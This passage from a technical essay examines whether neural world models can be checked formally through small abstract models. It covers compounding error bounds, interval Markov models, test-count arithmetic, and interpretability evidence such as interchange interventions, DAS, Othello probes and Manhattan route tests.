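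γε / (1 − γ)²

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, improve this to

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

and show that the new limit is the best possible. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the highest possible value is 100. The original lemma allows an error of 99 and the improved one an error of about 50. With γ = 0.999, the highest possible value is 1,000, the original lemma allows an error of 9,990, and the improved one about 909. The original goes wrong because it lets the model misplace a fresh 1% at every step, until it has misplaced more probability than exists. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the two distributions still overlaps after t steps, which is at least (1 − ε)^t. If harm is a state that a run can never leave, this gives the same limit of 0.63 after 100 steps as approximate bisimulation.

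The kind of one-step error matters too. In the theorems, it is misplaced probability. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that learned models have a reputation for compounding errors mainly because their training minimises a different error. IIA is reasonably close to the error in the theorems because it counts wrong outcomes.

There is one happier case, in which errors do not add up at all. Suppose a room's temperature above the outside air halves every hour, and a small model does the same but rounds the result to the nearest tenth of a degree. If the two start within 0.1 of each other, halving shrinks the gap to at most 0.05, rounding adds at most 0.05, and they stay within 0.1 forever. For systems like this, engineers look for a simulation function S, which satisfies

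S(x, y) ≥ max( d(x, y), S(x′, y′) )

Here d is the distance between the outputs, and x′ and y′ are the next states. *Control refinement for DAE systems* (2017) gives the full version, which pairs each step of the first system with the best match in the second. Once S is at most ε, the outputs stay within ε for any number of steps. According to *Approximate Bisimulation and Discretization of Hybrid CSP* (2016), which uses a related condition, the original system is therefore safe if everything the small model can reach is more than ε away from the unsafe region. This requires a meaningful distance between states, which labels like "near" and "far" lack. It also requires that errors do not grow from one step to the next, and a trained world model may well amplify small differences.

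### An interval model with a 1% allowance

The engineer can write her allowance into the small model by turning it into an interval Markov decision process, with a lower and an upper limit on each transition probability. The model checker then computes the worst case over all probabilities within the limits, as if an opponent picked them afresh at each step. For a fixed policy, the highest probability of harm within k + 1 steps is

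V(s, k + 1) = the maximum over allowed probabilities p of the sum over s′ of p(s′) × V(s′, k)

where V is 1 for a harmful state. Finding the maximum is easy. The program gives each next state its lower limit, then hands out the remaining probability to the most dangerous next states first, until they reach their upper limits.

Suppose the small model gives a 0.0001 chance of harm per step, and the horizon is 1,000 steps. According to the small model alone, the total probability of harm is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or 9.5%. But the network's behavior differs from the small model's on up to 1% of steps, and nobody knows which state the network enters on those steps. A sound model has to allow for all of them ending in harm, which raises the upper limit to 0.0101 per step. The bound on the total probability is then 1 − 0.9899^1000, which is above 99.99%.

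To keep the total under 10%, harm per step must stay below 0.00010536. The small model already uses 0.0001 of that, which leaves about 0.0000054 for disagreement. If the engineer tests n randomly chosen steps and finds no disagreement, she can claim a rate below ε with 95% confidence when

(1 − ε)^n ≤ 0.05, or roughly n ≥ 3/ε

For ε = 0.0000054, this takes about 560,000 tests without one failure.

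| Disagreement per step that might cause harm | Bound on harm over 1,000 steps | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 300 |
| 0.001 | 67% | 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 18% | 30,000 |
| 0.0000054 | 10% | 560,000 |

A single failure raises the last count to nearly 900,000. The engineer must also choose the number of tests in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good would invalidate the 95% confidence level. Confidence sequences, discussed later, avoid this restriction.

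If the policy is fixed, the probability of harm can be estimated without the small model by running the network for 1,000 steps at a time and counting the harmful runs. If 29 runs are all harmless, that shows at 95% confidence that the probability of harm within 1,000 steps is below 10%. But if the true probability is 9.5%, there is only about a 6% chance that all 29 runs will be harmless, and telling 9.5% from 10% would take roughly 10,000 runs, or ten million steps. The result would also apply only to that policy and those starting conditions, whereas a valid interval model covers every policy that acts on its states.

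### Which average the bound needs

The calculation assumes that the limit of 0.0000054 holds in every abstract state the policy might visit, but a test set gives only an average across states. If one abstract state makes up 0.1% of 560,000 tests, it is tested about 560 times. Even if none of those tests fails, the engineer can claim only that the error rate there is below about 0.5%. For a policy that spends all 1,000 steps in that state, the bound on harm is 99.6% instead of 10%.

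An average error can still be used in a bound if the tests resemble what the policy will do. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second simulation lemma that uses the average error over the training data and adds a term for how far the policy differs from the one that collected the data. The extra term can be large. If a policy visits some states 100 times as often as the tests did, an average error of 1% could become 100%. A policy optimised on the small model is especially likely to have this problem, because the optimisation favours states where the small model wrongly predicts a good outcome.

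The alternative is to test each abstract state separately. With five yes-or-no variables and two actions, there are 64 combinations of state and action. If a policy might spend the whole run in any one of them, each needs its own limit of 0.0000054. For all 64 limits to hold at once with 95% confidence, the engineer can divide the allowed 5% chance of error equally among them. Each combination then requires about 1.3 million tests, for a total of more than 85 million. With twenty variables, the total is nearly seven trillion.

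Testing each abstract state separately still misses variation within the state. If the network is deterministic, a given activation vector x either follows the small model's prediction or does not, so its error is 0 or 1, and a limit of 1% at every x allows no errors at all. A measured rate of 1% in an abstract state therefore describes how often runs land on values of x where the prediction fails. That frequency can change from step to step, as it did in the near/far example. A world model that predicts probabilities can have an error of 1% at every x, but someone still has to show that it does.

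An average score is especially uninformative when harm is rare. Suppose the network predicts harm on 0.01% of steps, and someone deletes every harmful transition from the small model. The small model is now wrong on 0.01% of steps, so it scores 99.99%, and a model checker proves that harm is impossible in it. Testing dangerous states more often would expose the fault, but the engineer needs to know which states are dangerous and how to produce them.

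### When a loose bound is still useful

Dalrymple's reply that a loose bound can still be sound is right for an interval model whose limits contain the true probabilities, but it doesn't apply to a 1% allowance taken from an average. Over one step, that allowance bounds the probability of harm at 1.01%. This bound is unsound because the true probability could be 100% if the policy starts in one of the rare states where the small model is always wrong.

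If the limits are valid, even a 1% allowance per step gives a bound of only 4.9% over five steps. That may be good enough for a brief manoeuvre after which the machine stops and a person looks at it. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* notes that some researchers similarly run their learned models for fewer than ten steps at a time because the errors compound.

A loose limit also raises the bound less if it applies only where a disagreement could cause harm. Suppose a disagreement is dangerous only in "near", and the engineer can prove that no run spends more than ten of its 1,000 steps there. Only those ten steps need the 1% allowance, and the bound falls from over 99.99% to 18%. That is far too high for a passenger train, but it might be acceptable for a warehouse robot if "harm" means a dropped parcel. If it isn't acceptable, the engineer at least knows to focus her next tests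 on "near".

### Worst-case guarantees in recent work

Research on causal abstraction has begun to replace averages with worst cases, but so far mainly over distributions rather than individual states. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) learns the linear state map with the smallest expected error in the worst environment near the observed one. "Near" means within a chosen Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. This protects against a test distribution that differs slightly from the observed one. The error within each environment is still an average, so it can be small even if the map is badly wrong on a rare state.

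*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn the error that remains after fitting a map between two models into a guaranteed interval for the answer to a causal question. Its example is a respiratory therapy that doctors have studied in city hospitals and now want to use in a rural region. The interval holds for every region that differs from the city by no more than a stated amount. In the experiments, the intervals contained the true answers when this amount was large enough to cover the actual difference. The general interval was sometimes too wide to be informative. A narrower version, for users who can state the direction and size of the expected change, remained informative. Such an interval is much closer to what a safety bound needs than an IIA score is. But the two models have the same variables, and the learning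 algorithm is for linear models with additive noise, so the method does not yet apply to a large network and a handful of abstract variables.

A method from control engineering does cover every concrete state in a region. *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software tool that builds an interval Markov decision process from samples of a simulator, without using the simulator's equations. The tool needs a Lipschitz constant L, such that moving the starting point by a distance r moves the next state by at most L × r if the random noise is the same. For each region and action, it samples starting points and records the next states. It then draws a ball around each recorded next state, large enough to contain the next state from anywhere else in the region. Balls that lie wholly inside a target region count towards the lower limit on the transition probability, and balls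 that touch it count towards the upper limit. A standard statistical formula (Clopper–Pearson) widens both limits to allow for the finite sample. The tool divides the permitted chance of error among all the intervals, so that the whole model is sound with a confidence the user chooses.

*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that this kind of enlargement can add transitions that never occur in the samples. In the near/far example, a step within "far" only subtracts 0.1, so L is 1. But "far" is 0.5 wide, and the ball around every sampled next state overlaps both "near" and "far". The interval for each transition therefore runs from 0 to 1, however many samples the engineer takes.

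Smaller regions give tighter intervals, but more of them are needed to cover the state space. For a pendulum with two state dimensions, Badings and colleagues use 40,000 regions and three actions. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) estimates each dimension of the next state separately, which is valid only if the dimensions are independent given the current state and action. Its guaranteed probabilities of success were up to 25 percentage points higher than those of a leading method without this factoring, and it used up to 23 times less memory. Its benchmarks include a robot with four state dimensions. A world model that carries 32 numbers from step to step would be much harder. If five abstract variables divide its state space into only 32 regions, each region is likely to be very wide. Unless L is tiny, most balls will touch many regions, and the intervals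 will span almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

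## Interchange scores measured in trained networks

The 99% IIA in those calculations was only an example. Measured scores range from no better than guessing to 100%, depending on the network, the hypothesis about its variables and where in the network the experimenter looks. Most of the experiments so far use networks that do sums or classify text or images. Such networks are easier to test than world models because each input has one right answer.

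### Distributed alignment search

An experimenter who swaps single units can miss a variable that the network spreads over several. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a tiny network that computes "p and q" from two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

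h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, which happens only when p and q are both 1. Suppose we hypothesize that h₁ stores p and h₂ stores q. To test this, we take h₁ from a run on the source (1, 1), where it is 0.60, and put it into a run on the base (0, 1), where h₂ is 0.94. In the high-level model, p and q are now both 1, so it predicts "true". But the network's total is only 1.54, so it outputs "false". Trying every ordered pair of inputs for each unit takes 32 swaps. The network's output matches the high-level model's in 30 of them, so the IIA is 93.75%.

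The network stores p and q separately, each in a combination of h₁ and h₂ rather than in a single unit. The combination 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ equals p, and the perpendicular combination equals q. When we swap each in turn and leave the other alone, all 32 swaps match.

In a larger network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it:

1. The experimenter chooses a high-level model, a layer of the network and a number of dimensions, k, for each variable. She starts with an arbitrary rotation R of the layer's activations.
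2. She runs the network on a base and a source, and rotates both activation vectors.
3. She replaces the first k coordinates of the base's rotated vector with the source's, rotates the result back and lets the network finish its run.
4. She compares the network's output with what the high-level model gives after the corresponding swap.
5. She adjusts R by gradient descent, which makes small changes that reduce the mismatch, and repeats the process with new pairs. The network's own weights never change.

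The activations that she writes into the network in the third step are

h = R⁻¹( P·R·h_source + (I − P)·R·h_base )

where P keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero, and I − P does the opposite. A second variable would get the next k coordinates. Any coordinates left over keep their base values, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes them as a subspace for activity with no causal relevance. The learned rotation is the alignment map.

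Plain DAS does not learn k, so *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) trains a separate rotation for each of several values of k and keeps the best. It then scores that rotation on held-out swaps, which matters because a large rotation has enough parameters to fit peculiarities of its training pairs.

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small feedforward network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They hypothesized that the network first computes whether each pair matches. In a layer of 16 units, with eight dimensions for each variable, DAS found a rotation with an IIA of 1.00, while the nearest alignment to whole units scored 0.73. The same hypothesis scored at most 0.67 in the second layer and about 0.5 in the third, which is chance level for a true-or-false output.

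Their other network was BERT, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differ in a single word. "He is in a taxi" implies "he is in a car", but negation reverses the direction. The high-level model has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the differing word in the first sentence implies the one in the second. In the ninth of BERT's 12 layers, the IIA was again 1.00.

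Geiger and colleagues then examined the subspace that held "the first word implies the second". A further rotation recovered the identity of a word with an IIA of 0.98, so BERT was storing two words there rather than the relation between them. This does not rule out using the relation as an abstract variable, since a state map can discard detail. But the map must then compute the relation correctly from the two words for every pair that could occur.

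These scores are somewhat inflated, because they were measured on the same swaps used to learn the rotation and each is the best of three training runs. The paper also reports a brute-force search over groups of units, but the nine scores from that search are identical in the tables for the two networks, so one set is probably a copying error.

### An early test on a large language model

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. Each of Alpaca's activation vectors has 4,096 numbers, so trying every value of k is impractical. The paper's version, Boundless DAS, learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation. It gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1, depending on which side of a movable boundary the coordinate lies on, and mixes base and source in proportion to the weights.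 During training, the weights move towards 0 or 1. Where Boundless DAS succeeded, each variable needed only 5–10% of the space.

Alpaca had to say whether an amount of money lay between two limits given in the instructions, and it was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues compared four hypotheses about how it does this. All four would give the right answer to every question, so correct answers alone could not distinguish them.

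| Variables in the high-level model | Best IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The two limits, stored together | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The last column is needed to interpret the others. For the hypothesis that scores 0.72, for example, a random rotation scores about 0.60. Wu and colleagues reasonably conclude that Alpaca checks the amount against each limit. As with BERT, though, the reported figures are the best of many. They are the highest over seven layers and a range of positions in the text, using the best of three runs.

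On 1,000 questions that Alpaca answered wrongly, the two-limit hypothesis still scored 0.71. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the network uses the same variables when it fails. That seems plausible, but it doesn't help a verifier much. Their high-level model always gives the right answer, so a model checker run on it would miss Alpaca's mistakes. To use the result in a proof, someone would have to add those mistakes to the high-level model.

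### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Scores from different papers are hard to compare when the papers use different tasks and swaps. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that fixes both. Researchers submit a location in a network and a transformation of the activations there, and the benchmark scores them by intervention on a private test set. The tasks include addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about colours, school science questions, and sentences in which the model must work out who received an object. The four main networks are language models with up to eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

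DAS did best at locating causal variables. Sparse autoencoders, which learn to re-express activations as a large set of features with only a few active at a time, did no better than the network's raw units. This is disappointing for model checking because a sparse autoencoder needs no hypothesis and might have revealed variables that nobody had thought of, whereas DAS can only find variables that someone has already specified. The loss is limited, because the engineer has to start from the safety property anyway and should know at least some of the variables she needs.

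Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition that used the benchmark. The only team to enter for causal variables improved significantly on earlier results with low-dimensional and non-linear transformations. (Whether a gain from a non-linear map is real progress is a separate problem.)

The benchmark is good for ranking methods, which is its purpose, but it wasn't built to support proofs. It concentrates on tasks that a given network gets right at least 75% of the time, and so avoids cases where the network mostly fails. Its public and private test sets range from 50 examples each for the colour questions to 1,188 for the easier science questions. If the 50 examples are independent tests, even a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%. Every task ends after one answer, so the benchmark doesn't test whether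 errors accumulate over a run.

### Small models that hold for some inputs

An IIA of 70% might describe a hypothesis that is exactly right for some inputs and wrong for others. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) look for such cases in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* and give each kind of input its own hypothesis.

GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, was fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10. In the early layers, DAS found the three numbers stored separately. In the last layer, it found only the total. In the layers between, the sum of the first two numbers was the most accurate partial sum, but none was perfect. The network seems to move gradually from one stage to the next, at different layers for different inputs.

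There are only 1,000 possible inputs, so Pîslar and colleagues could test each hypothesis on every pair of them, in both directions. They then sorted the inputs into groups with a greedy algorithm. For each hypothesis, it ranks the inputs by how many successful swaps they take part in, then adds them to a group in that order for as long as the group's IIA stays above a chosen threshold. It assigns the largest group to its hypothesis and repeats with the remaining inputs. The algorithm assigns any inputs left at the end to a trivial model, which maps each input directly to the answer and is always right but explains nothing. Coverage is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model.

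The clearest figures on the trade-off between coverage and accuracy come from a second task, in which the same kind of network evaluates short logical expressions, with 64 possible inputs. At a threshold of 100%, where every swap within a group must succeed, a single hypothesis covers at most half of the inputs, while two combinations of two hypotheses cover 75% and 88%. At a threshold of 80%, a single hypothesis covers every input, so combining no longer helps. For the sums, combinations similarly helped at thresholds of 90% and above but not at 80%.

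Earlier work by some of the same researchers looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap succeeds. Pîslar and colleagues consider that too strict, because a single failure counts as total failure. A safety proof has to be just as strict, so only their results at 100% are of much use to a verifier. Even at 100%, the score covers only swaps between inputs in the same group. If there are two groups of equal size, it leaves out half of all ordered pairs of covered inputs.

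Suppose, though, that an engineer has a small model of a world model that is exact on 88% of its states. She could treat the other 12% as unknown and add a transition from each of them to every abstract state, including "collided". The result would be sound but probably useless. If a run has a 12% chance of landing on an unknown state at each step, independently of earlier steps, it has a 72% chance of reaching one within ten steps. From there, the model checker has to count a collision as possible.

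She would do better to prove that runs starting in the covered part never leave it, in which case the other states don't matter. If she can't, she could add a monitor that stops the machine whenever it reaches an uncovered state. The proof would then hold until the machine stops. This works well for a cart, which can brake, but not for an aircraft.

Both plans need a way to recognise a covered state that nobody has tried. Pîslar and colleagues produce groups as lists of inputs, which works for 64 or 1,000 inputs but not when the state varies continuously. The engineer would have to replace the list with a rule, such as "the first number is at most 3", and prove that the hypothesis holds everywhere the rule applies.

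### Training a network to have the variables

Instead of searching a finished network for variables, an engineer can decide where each variable should be and train the network until the swaps match. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, call this interchange intervention training (IIT). Their small example is another network for "p and q", with

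h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q and h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1, and it gets all four inputs right. We take h₁ from a run on (1, 0), where it is 0.45, and put it into a run on (0, 1), where h₂ is 0.5. The high-level model has p = 1 from the source and q = 1 from the base, so it predicts "true", but the network's sum is 0.95, so it outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%.

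IIT uses a swap as a training example, with the high-level model's output as the correct answer. Gradient descent then changes the network's weights, which DAS keeps fixed. After one update, the weight on p in h₁ rises from 0.45 to about 0.50 and the weight on q in h₂ from 0.5 to about 0.55, with smaller changes elsewhere. All 32 swaps then match the high-level model, so the IIA is 100%, and the network still gets all four inputs right.

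Geiger and colleagues also tried IIT on an image network. Each image is a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three the network should output. The high-level model has a variable for each digit. Some combinations of digit and position, such as a 1 at the top right, appear only in the test images.

| Training method | Correct answers on test images | IIA on training images | IIA on test images |
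|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00% | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| Extra images made by exchanging quadrants | 90.90% | 98.90% | 92.00% |
| IIT | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |
| IIT, plus training to predict each digit from its quadrant's activations | 96.01% | 99.10% | 96.64% |
| IIT without swaps between positions | 0.09% | 99.47% | 16.88% |

IIT clearly helped, but the last row shows that a high IIA on the training images doesn't guarantee a high IIA on the test images. In the full version, a swap can move a digit's activations from one position to another, so the network learns to handle a 1 at the top right even though no training image has one there. Without those swaps, the network had the highest IIA of all on the training images (99.47%) and the lowest on the test images.

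Designing the variables into the network looks more promising than finding them afterwards. The engineer can choose variables that fit the safety property. She also fixes their location in advance, so a high score can't come from a flexible search finding a rotation that scores well by chance. Correct behaviour also doesn't guarantee that the network has the variables. When Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on a harder sentence-comparison task, extra training data gave perfect accuracy but very low IIA, while IIT gave nearly 100% on both.

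The engineer can use this method only if she can retrain the network, and she must write the high-level model first. For a world model, this means supplying the transitions between abstract states. If she gets them wrong, training will make the network wrong too. For example, training on the rule "far stays far" would teach the network that a run never reaches "near".

IIT also does not guarantee that the variables work in new conditions. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to follow commands in a grid world, with variables that included the horizontal and vertical distance to a target. With the same kind of extra prediction task, the IIA was 75% for new combinations involving size but only 8% for action sequences of new lengths, which is worrying for proofs over a long horizon.

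An engineer who controls the training should probably build the variables into the network. If a test fails, she can train on the failure, whereas someone studying a finished network can only change the hypothesis. But she still needs a proof that covers the states she never trained on. Geiger and colleagues prove that the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network if the training error is exactly zero on every pair of inputs, but they don't expect the error to reach zero in general.

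### Inputs and swaps outside the sample

A high IIA on held-out swaps, well above the score of a random rotation, is good evidence that the network uses a variable on inputs like those in the sample. The result sometimes extends to other inputs. Wu and colleagues learned a rotation for Alpaca with limits of $5.49 and $8.49. It scored 0.94 with those limits and 0.95 with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. The two-limit hypothesis still scored 0.83 both when they put irrelevant text before the question and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

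Such transfer tests can expose a spurious result. Wu and colleagues applied Boundless DAS to a network with the same design but random weights and measured an IIA of up to 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer. On the transfer tests, the IIA fell to 0%.

But a transfer test only adds another sample. Wu and colleagues kept the two limits $2.50 to $7.50 apart because Alpaca made too many errors outside that range, so their main scores don't cover narrower or wider brackets. Even within that range, amounts in whole cents give about 250 million questions and about 6 × 10^16 ordered pairs of base and source, so a million swaps would cover about one pair in 60 billion.

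*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) takes a perfect IIA for every variable to mean that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and the high-level model. Even a perfect score on sampled swaps would not establish this for a network like Alpaca.

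## Interventions on networks that model an environment

The networks in the last section each give one answer and stop. A neural world model takes its own prediction and predicts again from there, so a model checker needs to know which abstract state follows which. If the network also takes an action a, the one-step equation becomes

τ(f(x, a)) = g(τ(x), a) for every x and every a

Few experiments have tested anything like this. Most experiments change one variable at one moment and look at the network's next output, which can show whether the network uses the variable but not what value the variable takes afterwards. Searches up to October 2026 found no study that measures how often the equation holds for abstract variables in a trained world model that takes actions.

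### What it takes to contain a world model

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses the term for something inside a network rather than the network itself. In its example, a network steers a robot vacuum cleaner using camera images. The living room is too complicated to describe, but the robot's position on a floor plan is enough to determine how it should move. The network contains a world model if a simple function recovers this position from the activations. That function is a state map, and "simple" often means linear. Without such a limit, the condition would mean little, because a complicated enough function could work out the position from the camera image on its own.

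Two further conditions rule out trivial cases. A world model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function recovers the same state directly from the input. For example, counts of which words appear together already contain a rough linear model of geography, so finding one in a network that takes such counts as input is little evidence that the network learned it. A world model counts as "emergent" only if no equally simple function recovers the state from the output. A network trained to report a writer's mood fails this condition for mood, because its output already gives the mood.

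An engineer who wants a safety proof can ignore both conditions. They help to settle whether a network has done something surprising, which she doesn't need it to do. A good world model of the cart would fail the second condition, because the present gap can be computed by adding one to the gap it predicts after a move.

The condition she does need is the one that Li and colleagues call causal. Let z be the activations at some layer, f₂ the rest of the network, and h a function that picks out one aspect of the output. The world model is causal if some function φ of the abstract state predicts that aspect:

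h(f₂(z)) = φ(τ(z))

One example is a neuron in a network that predicts the next character of Amazon reviews. The neuron's activation tracked the writer's sentiment. The network generated negative text when researchers fixed the activation at 0 and positive text when they fixed it at 1. Here h is a human reader's judgement of the text.

If the network's output is its own next vector of activations, we can replace h with τ, and the condition becomes the one-step equation for a fixed action. Li and colleagues deal only with how a network represents a state and leave the effects of actions to future work. They suggest testing the causal condition on activations that no input produces, a test that would have exposed the network that stored the cart's gap twice.

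### Othello boards, mazes and shuffled objects

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and flip the discs they trap. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2023) trained a transformer on lists of moves without showing it a board. It learned to predict legal moves, and a probe could recover the contents of each square from the network's activations. The researchers then altered the activations until the probe gave a different colour for one square, and checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the edited board. Across 1,000 such edits, the network made an average of 0.12 errors per edit, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The edits worked about as well for boards that cannot occur in play.

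Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found a simpler state map, in which the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move rather than whether it is black or white. A linear probe can read this. However, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that closer study of the same network also found various brittle heuristics. They conclude that an approximate match is evidence for a world model that explains only part of what a network does.

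These edits changed one square at one moment, and the researchers checked the set of legal moves, which depends on the present board. To test a transition, they would have to edit the board, add a move to the list, and check whether the network's next board follows from the edited one.

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies et al., 2024) also found features in the activations of maze-solving transformers that stand for open connections between neighbouring cells. Switching a feature on changed the network's route more reliably than switching one off. The networks could use more connections than any training maze contained when the researchers added the extra ones through the activations, but failed when given the same mazes as input. So the networks could use some activations that no training input had produced. But the connections in a maze never change, so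 this experiment has no transitions between sets of connections to test.

A transformer may not compute each state from the previous one. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to follow a set of objects through a series of shuffles and give the final order. The networks learned to combine neighbouring shuffles, then neighbouring pairs, and so on, so that eight shuffles take three rounds, rather than update the order after each shuffle as a person probably would. Some also learned a shortcut that first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which halves the possible answers.

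With this method, the network never computes the order after the eighth shuffle from the order after the seventh. An engineer could still read both orders from the activations and record a transition between them, but overwriting the seventh order might not change the eighth. The tests that the shuffling networks passed covered how they combine shuffles, not transitions between successive states. A recurrent network suits the proposal better because it has to compute its next vector from the current one.

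### Belief states

Often the network's inputs do not determine the true state. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of being faulty. A faulty machine beeps half the time, and a working one beeps a tenth of the time. After one beep, the chance of a fault is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.09), or 36%, and after two it is 74%. This probability is called a belief state. It contains everything in the history that helps to predict the next beep, and a fixed rule updates it after each new observation.

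Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov processes, in which an unobserved state changes at random and produces visible symbols. A linear map from the activations recovered the belief states of an ideal observer, though in some cases the map had to combine several layers. For one process with three hidden states, the belief states formed a fractal pattern, and the activations reproduced it.

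A belief state seems well suited to be an abstract state because it comes with its own transition rule. However, Shai and colleagues fitted a regression and did not intervene, so they showed that the beliefs can be read from the network, not that the network uses them to predict. Beliefs are also real numbers, and even our beeping machine has infinitely many, so we would have to group them into bands such as "probably sound" and "probably faulty" for a model checker. Two histories in the same band could then lead to different bands after the next beep, as happened with "near" and "far".

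### Histories that end in the same state

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use a different kind of test, based only on behaviour. The worlds they study are deterministic finite automata, which are transition systems where each pair of a state and a symbol leads to exactly one next state. Two histories that end in the same state must allow the same continuations, and two that end in different states must differ in at least one possible continuation.

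That continuation may be long, so accuracy on the next step can be misleading. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, with no winner. Any column with space is a legal move. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, will choose a legal move on more than 99% of boards if the columns are 1,000 discs high.

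Their main experiment uses routes through Manhattan, which they represent as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers to predict the next turn, given a starting point, a destination and the turns so far. The three sets of routes consisted of shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, and random walks.

They then applied two tests. The compression test takes two routes to the same state (an intersection and a destination) and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. A network "accepts" a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. The continuations should be the same, so a pair of routes scores 1 if the test finds no difference and 0 if it finds one. The distinction test takes routes to two different states. Its recall is the share of the real differences between the two states that the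 network reproduces, and its precision is the share of the network's differences that are real.

| Training routes | Valid next turn | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest paths with changed lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

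The 100% figures for the next turn are rounded, and no network was perfect. The network trained on shortest paths also performed well, and 97% of its routes between new pairs of points were the shortest possible.

The bottom row is the most instructive for model checking. For half of the combinations of intersection and destination tested, the network accepts different continuations depending on the route taken to the intersection. An engineer might well choose these combinations, of which there are about 21 million, as her abstract states, because a linear probe finds the current intersection 99% of the time and the destination is part of the input. A sound model would then need transitions for everything the network might do after any route to an intersection, including turns into streets that don't exist.

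The compression test is strict. It counts a difference even when a turn has a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after another, so a low score doesn't show how large the differences are. The effects on navigation were large, though. Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the network's turn with another legal one, as if the driver had met a detour. The share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest paths fell from 99% to about two-thirds with detours on 1% of turns, and to below one in ten with detours on 10% of turns. The network trained on random walks was much more robust, and still produced valid routes 74% of the time with random detours on three-quarters of turns.

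A detour takes the driver off the shortest path, to states that hardly ever appear in the training routes. A model checker also reaches such states, because it has to follow every action from every state it reaches. Random walks are better training data for this purpose than expert routes. In Othello too, a network trained on synthetic games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games treated the two openings differently in most pairs that lead to the same board.

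The errors were also not random. Vafa and colleagues drew a map from the routes that the random-walk network produced, and found streets running in impossible directions and crossing over one another. When they drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate as the network's, it was much closer to the real Manhattan. A bound that treats the network's errors as independent would therefore be hard to justify.

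They also gave seating puzzles to large language models of the time. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 21% for compression. The best score was 53%, from Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters. The paper's text says that no model exceeded 40%, but its table contradicts this. Newer models may do better.

These tests examine transitions, which the edits to Othello boards do not, because they use continuations of many steps. But they look only at the network's inputs and outputs. A compression failure shows that intersections are the wrong states for this network without showing which states would be right. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would add that passing the tests proves little about the network's internals, since a lookup table can predict every board in tic-tac-toe.

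In a later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues trained a transformer on planetary orbits. It predicted orbits well but did not apply Newton's laws when they adapted it to related physics problems. They suggest it had learned rules of thumb specific to its original task.

### Editing a latent world model

Latent world models are the networks closest to the proposal. They learn a compact internal state and predict how it changes under an action. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes the best-known one, DreamerV3. DreamerV3's state consists of a vector that it updates deterministically at each step and a set of discrete variables that it samples. It predicts the next state from the previous state and the action, and trains its policy on sequences of predicted states instead of on images.

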